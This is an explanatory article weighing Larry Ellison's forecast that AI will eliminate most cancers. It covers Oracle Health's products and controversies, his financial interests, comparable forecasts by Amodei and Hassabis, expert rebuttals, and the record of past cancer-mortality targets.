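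Seema Verma, who later interviewed Ellison on stage in Las Vegas, declined to attend a congressional hearing on the project on 2 September because of scheduling conflicts, Hughes reports. The House Veterans' Affairs Committee responded by voting 19 to 0 to subpoena Ellison and Oracle's chief executive, Mike Sicilia, according to Graham (2026), in *House panel subpoenas Oracle heads over VA health record overhaul's ballooning costs*. Ellison made his forecast about cancer less than eight weeks later. Sicilia testified on 19 November that Oracle's leaders had not influenced the contract negotiations, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Oracle leaders did not influence negotiations on overrun VA contract, CEO testifies*.

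Oracle has also lost customers in the wider hospital market. KLAS Research, which surveys buyers of hospital software, estimated that Epic's share of American general hospitals rose from about 33% at the end of 2021 to 42% at the end of 2024, while Oracle's fell from about 24% to 23%. In 2024 alone, Oracle lost a net 74 hospitals. Hackers broke into some of Cerner's old servers in early 2025, and by July 2026 the list of affected health systems had grown to 25 (Bruce, 2026, *Oracle Health in the last 30 days*). *Oracle Health chairman steps down* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that David Feinberg, who ran Cerner before Oracle bought it, was stepping down as chairman of Oracle's health business. He will stay on as an adviser.

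Oracle's health business also shows signs of progress. Oracle launched its rebuilt EHR in August 2025 and has since had it certified for outpatient clinics in the United States. In November 2026 Shore Medical Center in New Jersey agreed to use an AI-powered Oracle EHR throughout its hospital and clinics, according to WebWire's *New Jersey-based Shore Medical Center and Shore Physicians Group Select Oracle Health's*. Oracle also sells an AI agent that listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Oracle says the agent cuts doctors' documentation time by 30%.

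Oracle holds more than 120 million anonymised patient records, which may be its most valuable contribution to cancer research. Researchers could use them to look for unexpected side effects, compare how patients fare on different drugs or plan a trial. They would still need randomised trials to confirm most findings, because doctors choose treatments partly based on how ill each patient is. Oracle contributes less directly to drug discovery, by renting computing power to Absci, a company that uses AI to design drugs.

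### The oncology records system

Cancer treatment is difficult to record. A patient may have surgery, several courses of chemotherapy and radiotherapy, often in different departments, and a chemotherapy dose can depend on body size, kidney function and that morning's blood count. Oracle wants its new oncology electronic health record (EHR) to combine this information with AI and treatment advice (Kobus-McAllister, 2026, *Oracle Unveils New Oncology EHR With Embedded AI*).

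Alfred Health, a hospital group in Melbourne, was already using an Oracle oncology EHR in 2024 (HIT Consultant, *Alfred Health Deploys Oracle Oncology EHR to Enhance Cancer Care*, 2024). In November 2025, Oracle (2025) announced that it would work on a new one with the Cancer Center Informatics Society (Ci4CC), a non-profit group that brings together American cancer centres and companies. The society's working groups for 2026 and 2027 are still planning the first phase, according to Ci4CC's *Shaping Tomorrow's Cancer Care with Oracle*.

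Oracle was therefore still deciding at least some of what the product would do when it made the announcement on 23 September 2026. In the subheading, reproduced by Targeted News Service, Oracle wrote that the system "is expected to empower care teams", which is how companies tend to describe things customers can't use yet.

### Reading another company's records

A hospital that already runs Epic is unlikely to replace its whole EHR to get a better cancer module, because switching can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Ellison proposes selling it the module alone. "There's no data migration. There's no new training," he said in Las Vegas, according to Smith. He added that Oracle's module might or might not be better than Epic's and that the hospital could decide.

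The module would read Epic's records through two technical standards. The first, FHIR, divides a medical record into pieces, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a test result, and each piece has the same layout whichever company's software holds it. The second is a shared set of codes for laboratory tests, in which haemoglobin in the blood is 718-7. Oracle's module could therefore request a patient's haemoglobin results from Epic's system regardless of how Epic stores them.

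The second standard, SMART, controls access to patient data. When a doctor opens the module from within Epic, Epic's server gives it a temporary digital key that works only for the kinds of information the hospital has approved, and usually for one patient at a time. The module uses the key to request the patient's diagnoses, drugs and recent blood tests, then displays them on its own screen. The hospital doesn't have to move the original records out of Epic.

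This approach works. Three hospitals in Melbourne use it in the opposite direction, running another company's drug-dosing program inside Oracle's EHR. US regulations have also required EHR companies to provide this kind of standard interface since the end of 2022, so Epic can't simply refuse.

Ellison also said that Oracle's oncology module could read anything Epic's could, which goes too far. Epic's module can use everything in Epic's own database, while the regulations require companies to share only a defined set of information. The details that matter most in cancer, such as how far a tumour has shrunk or why a patient stopped chemotherapy, are often in doctors' notes. AI can extract much of this, but it will make some mistakes.

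A module that writes to patient records would do more than one that only reads them and offers advice, but it would be much harder to install. A chemotherapy order has to reach the pharmacist who prepares the drugs and the nurse who gives them, and both may be working in Epic. If the two systems show different doses, the result could be fatal, so hospitals will want to test the connection thoroughly. Their staff will also need at least some training.

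### What customers can use now

Ellison and Oracle often discuss finished and planned products together. In early December 2026 the position was roughly as follows.

| Product | Available | Announced or planned |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent for doctors' notes | In American clinics, hospital wards and emergency departments | More functions |
| Rebuilt EHR | Certified for American outpatient clinics | Full hospital functions, which Oracle planned for 2026 |
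| Patient portal | AI that explains records, since August 2026 | A national version covering rival EHRs, due to reach its first users in November |
| Oncology EHR | Earlier version, in use in Melbourne | New version, including the module for Epic hospitals |

The portal's AI does not diagnose patients or recommend treatment. Oracle designed it to tell people with medical questions to see their doctor, or to call 911 in an emergency. This is sensible, but it does far less than the AI that Ellison expects to eliminate most cancers.

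The products that matter most to the forecast are mainly in the right-hand column, as is Oracle's non-binding agreement with AstraZeneca on finding patients for trials. Even if everything arrives on time, this software would mostly help doctors use existing treatments better. That could save lives, especially at small hospitals without cancer specialists, but Oracle would need to compare deaths at hospitals with and without its software to show how many.

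### Ellison's interest in the forecast

Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle, so each $10 billion added to the company's market value makes him about $4 billion richer. Hospitals and governments have more reason to buy Oracle's electronic health record software and databases if they expect AI to transform cancer treatment. Tony Blair, who interviewed Ellison in Dubai, runs an institute that has campaigned for Britain to make more use of its health data. Ellison's foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million to the institute since 2021, according to the investigative group Lighthouse Reports.

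Ellison's largest financial interest is probably in data centres. In 2025 Oracle agreed to provide OpenAI with computing power reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years. To deliver it, Oracle must borrow heavily and find enough land and electricity, often in places where people object to new data centres. A cure for cancer is one of the most appealing reasons for building them. EIT also intends to profit from its discoveries, so Ellison could make money from both a new treatment and the computers used to design it.

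Ellison's financial interest does not make his forecast false. He may have invested in AI and hospital software because he believes AI will cure cancer. He also gave hundreds of millions of dollars to research on ageing with no prospect of a profit, and his mother's death from cancer gives him a personal reason to care.

But his interest does affect how much anyone should learn from the fact that he made the forecast. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that, before hearing him, you think the forecast has a 10% chance of coming true. Suppose also that he would make it 90% of the time if it were going to come true and 60% of the time if it weren't, because it helps his business either way. After hearing him, you should put the chance at

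(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

If the same forecast came from an expert with nothing to sell, who would make it only 5% of the time if it weren't going to come true, the same calculation would put the chance of it coming true at about 67%. Ellison's financial interest makes his forecast weaker evidence, but it still shouldn't lower the chance below 10%.

Moderna and Merck had an even more direct interest in saying that their melanoma vaccine worked. But their claim deserves much more confidence than Ellison's because a large placebo-controlled trial supports it, while Ellison has published nothing comparable to support his timeline.

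## How medical researchers received the timeline

No oncologist, cancer biologist or cancer organisation appears to have replied publicly to Ellison's October 2026 forecast, whereas his earlier claim about a 48-hour vaccine started an argument on social media. Most researchers may never have heard the forecast, since he made it during a talk about hospital software and the fullest reports were in Hebrew, so their silence probably doesn't mean they agreed with him.

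Two weeks later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a very similar prediction. Scientists and drug developers responded within hours. They were addressing Amodei, but many of their arguments also apply to Ellison's forecast.

### Press coverage and an online poll

The journalist Or-El gave the clearest warning about Ellison's forecast, telling her readers that it was not an agreed medical assessment, but she did not quote a doctor. Her longer article contrasted Ellison's optimism with a warning from Sam Altman, another speaker at the conference, that the road to this future is full of dangers. Altman seems to have been talking about AI in general, so his warning has little bearing on whether cancer can be cured by 2036.

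The English-language trade press mostly covered topics other than the cancer forecast. TechRadar ran one article on Ellison's idea of a universal high income and another, *'They're not done'* (Hale, 2026), on why he doesn't expect AI to put software companies out of business. Bruce and Smith concentrated on his offer to hospitals that use Epic. Even Nagraj, who put the forecast in her summary line, had universal income in the headline. The focus made sense for readers who buy or build software, but it gave few reporters a reason to call an oncologist.

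In early November an online poll asked which of Ellison's healthcare predictions would become routine within five years. Voters could tick as many of these as they liked:

- doctors use EHRs by voice instead of typing
- one patient portal covers every hospital
- AI makes it easy to get an insurer's approval for treatment
- hospitals combine modules from competing EHR companies
- cancer disappears
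- a robot is a better surgeon than any doctor
- none of these is likely

It isn't clear who ran the poll, how many people voted or what they chose. Most of the options concern hospital software, so the intended voters were probably people who work with it, and even full results would be weak evidence of what cancer researchers think. The question also used only Ellison's earlier deadline, so anyone who expected most cancers to be gone by 2036 but not by 2031 would have had to leave that box unchecked.

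### Amodei's forecast and the replies

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic released a video for investors considering buying its shares. In it, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). Anthropic's founders wrote more cautiously in their letter of "potentially curing" these diseases and bringing cures "within reach".

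Like Ellison, Amodei was speaking to people his company wanted money from. But his forecast was broader and reached far more people, with one post of the clip on X getting 2.45 million views. According to Constantin, Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. In Spain, Redacción Médica's *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026) reported that scientists found the forecast unconvincing.

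Most of the detailed replies appeared on X, many in answer to Meg Tirrell, a medical journalist who had asked what people in biology thought. Marcus (2026) collected some of them in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, called Amodei's claims "ludicrous", so his selection probably leans towards hostile replies, though it includes several people with relevant experience.

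| Who replied | Background | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Topol | Cardiologist who studies medical AI | Curing all these diseases in ten years is impossible, though AI will do a lot for health |
| Dave Ricks | Chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly | Much of biology is unknown, and randomised trials in people are the slowest step |
| Rod Wong | Doctor and biotech investor | AI will shorten development a lot, but nobody may skip animal tests, manufacturing or trials |
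| Nicolas Kirchuk | Chief executive of a precision oncology company | Trials make a cure within ten years very hard, but advanced cancer could become a chronic disease |
| Rich Law | Commented on drug discovery data | Data exist for less than 1% of biology, and drugs need five to eight years in trials |
| Stephen Davis | Cancer biologist in the drug industry | Called the claim "BS" without giving a reason |

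Topol's answer is more credible because he has no general objection to AI in medicine. He considers himself a superfan of Demis Hassabis, the AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind, and Hassabis recommended Topol's latest book, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. Ricks is also an unlikely opponent, since Lilly has invested heavily in AI and would profit from finding drugs faster. He said AI excited him but progress would probably be "steady and incremental".

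However, Topol and Lauterbach rejected the claim that AI would cure several diseases at once. Someone could agree with both of them and still think most cancers will be curable by 2036. Only two of the six people in the table say they work on cancer, and one of them gave no argument. The replies are good evidence that experienced people find such timelines implausible, but they are not a survey of cancer specialists.

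Several critics compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, the convicted founder of Theranos. The comparison is weak as an argument about cancer because Holmes lied about what her machines could already do, whereas Amodei was making a prediction, which can be badly wrong without being fraudulent.

### The case for compressing decades

Amodei explained his reasons at much greater length in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. That period would begin only when powerful AI arrived, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay also set a different goal for each disease. For cancer, Amodei thought incidence and mortality could both fall by 95% or more, although some rare and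 difficult cancers might remain.

He observes that a few discoveries, such as gene sequencing and CRISPR gene editing, have made much of modern biology possible. He thinks that with more talented researchers, such discoveries could come far more often. AI could do the work of a very large number of researchers, choosing experiments, directing laboratory work and inventing new methods as well as analysing data. Each new method would make the next discovery easier.

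To estimate roughly how much progress this would mean for Ellison's forecast, suppose that cancer death rates would otherwise keep falling at their recent pace and that AI fits the next 50 or 100 years of that decline into ten.

| | 50 years of progress | 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| United States, falling 1.5% a year | 53% lower | 78% lower |
| World, falling 0.8% a year | 33% lower | 55% lower |

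Fifty years of progress would just meet the 50% minimum in the United States, but the world would need closer to a hundred years. The table probably overstates what AI could achieve, because part of the past decline came from people quitting smoking, which better biology doesn't speed up.

Amodei's figure of 95% is harder to reach. He put the decline in cancer death rates at about 2% a year, and at that pace a 95% fall would take about 148 years. He must therefore expect AI to find much better treatments than those that produced the past trend, not just similar ones faster.

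Hassabis has given a similar timeline. When *60 Minutes* asked him in April 2025 whether AI could end disease, he said that was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". He reasoned that AI could cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. His opinion carries unusual weight because he shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. But he also runs a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, whose schedule has slipped. In January 2025 he expected its first drugs to enter human trials by the end of that year, and a year later he expected them to do so by the end of 2026.

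The most detailed reply to this way of thinking may be *How AI Can and Can't Cure Cancer*, a paper by Emilia Javorsky, a doctor who has worked on clinical trials. She argues that the promise of superintelligence curing cancer doesn't withstand scrutiny, according to Center for Humane Technology's *why superintelligence wont cure cancer*. Like Ellison, she lost a parent to cancer. She thinks AI could transform medicine if companies build it the right way, without racing towards superintelligence. She too has a cause to promote, since she works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against that race.

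In August 2026, Amodei acknowledged that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" and wrote that the best answer to critics would be "actually curing cancer", according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026).

### What cancer researchers have predicted

Some developers of cancer treatments are also optimistic, but they tend to promise less than Ellison. In October 2022 Uğur Şahin and Özlem Türeci, who founded BioNTech, said that cancer vaccines could be available before 2030. Paul Burton, then Moderna's chief medical officer, made a similar forecast in April 2023. After Moderna's phase 3 success in melanoma, the 2030 date looks realistic for at least one vaccine. In June 2026 a drug industry leader called a cure for certain cancers within ten years "realistic" (Stabile, 2026, *Cure for certain cancers is ‘realistic’ goal in next decade*).

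All three forecasts came from people with products to sell. But predicting that a vaccine will be available by 2030, or that certain cancers will be cured, is a much smaller claim than predicting that most cancers will disappear.

Cancer organisations have also set ambitious targets and have a poor record of meeting them. In the mid-1980s the US National Cancer Institute aimed to halve the American cancer death rate by 2000, but the rate fell by about 6%. In 1996 the American Cancer Society aimed to halve the 1990 rate by 2015. Tim Byers and colleagues later found that it had fallen by 26%.

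| Target | Period | Annual fall needed | Actual total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Institute: 50% lower | 1985–2000 | 4.5% | About 6% |
| American Cancer Society: 50% lower | 1990–2015 | 2.7% | 26% |
| American Cancer Society: 40% lower | 2015–2035 | 2.5% | Not yet known |
| US government's Cancer Moonshot: 50% lower | 2022–2047 | 2.7% | Not yet known |
| Ellison's forecast, at its least demanding | 2026–2036 | 6.7% | Not yet known |

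Andrew von Eschenbach, a cancer surgeon who ran the National Cancer Institute, set an even bolder target in 2003, when he called for an end to suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He thought people would still get cancer but would be able to live with it as a manageable disease. About 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015.

Organisations set targets partly to motivate people and raise money, so missing a target is less embarrassing than missing a forecast. But the people who chose these targets knew cancer medicine well and still expected progress to be several times faster than it was. They didn't have modern AI, but it is unclear whether AI is different enough from gene sequencing, targeted drugs and immunotherapy, which also raised great hopes, to bring the faster progress they expected.

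In 2023, Meredith Shiels and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute examined the Cancer Moonshot's target of halving the American cancer death rate in 25 years. They found that the rate had fallen by 2.3% a year between 2016 and 2019, mainly because lung cancer deaths fell. Even that pace, which has since slowed, would miss the target. They concluded that the country would need to keep up its progress against lung, bowel and breast cancer and find new strategies for prostate, liver and pancreatic cancer. Ellison's forecast would require more progress than the Moonshot target, in ten years instead of 25.

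In contrast to Ellison's forecast, the Global Burden of Disease researchers projected in September 2025 that annual cancer deaths worldwide would rise to 18.6 million in 2050, about 75% more than in 2024. They attributed the rise mainly to a larger and older population, and expected the age-adjusted death rate to fall by only about 6% over those 26 years.

Projections like this extend past trends, so they show what to expect without a sudden breakthrough. Neither the projections nor the targets measure what cancer researchers now believe about AI. A good survey asking researchers for the probability of halving cancer deaths by 2036 would be more useful than either.

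### Biology, trials and the word "cure"

Despite the insults, Amodei and his critics agree on several points. He acknowledges in his essay that experiments take time, that data are often scarce and that laws and habits slow progress. Most of the critics expect AI to improve medicine. The two sides disagree about how much these limits will matter over ten years.

Part of the disagreement is about what would count as a cure. The Argument notes that AI leaders use the word in different ways. When Hassabis talks about AlphaFold and cancer, he means a gradual improvement in drug discovery. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used the word about a dog whose owner had a personalised vaccine made with ChatGPT's help. In fact, the chatbot helped the owner find the right people and methods, and the treatment extended the dog's life.

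Kirchuk doubts that anyone will cure cancer within ten years. He thinks it realistic to make advanced cancer a chronic disease like HIV, but he gave no date for this. Deaths would fall sharply if most of these patients lived for decades, so he is close to agreeing with Ellison about the outcome if it is judged by deaths rather than cures.

The critics' most common argument is that AI cannot bypass trials and regulatory approval. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, attributes this view to drug executives and medical experts. But Amodei argues in his essay that trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only slightly better than old ones, and that trials would show a much better drug's benefit sooner, as they did with vemurafenib.

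The argument about clinical trials is much stronger against a 2031 deadline than a 2036 one. Kirchuk says that a drug entering trials today will reach patients in the 2030s, which could still be in time for the later deadline. Meeting it would then depend largely on how soon researchers find the necessary drugs.

That makes biology the main point of disagreement. Ricks called the map of biology "still largely a blank page", and Law estimated that data exist for less than 1% of it, though nobody can measure such a percentage exactly. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein structures because scientists had spent about fifty years collecting some 170,000 of them in a public database. No comparable database records what happens in patients when a drug blocks each possible target, let alone each pair of targets.

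Optimists reply that AI doesn't have to wait for others to collect data, because it can choose the most informative experiments and robots can run many of them at once. This should help a great deal with research on molecules and cells, where an experiment may take hours or days. It helps less with animal studies, because tumours take weeks or months to grow and many treatments that cure mice fail in people. The most important data come from patients, so researchers would have to learn much of the missing biology from the same trials that critics say are too slow.
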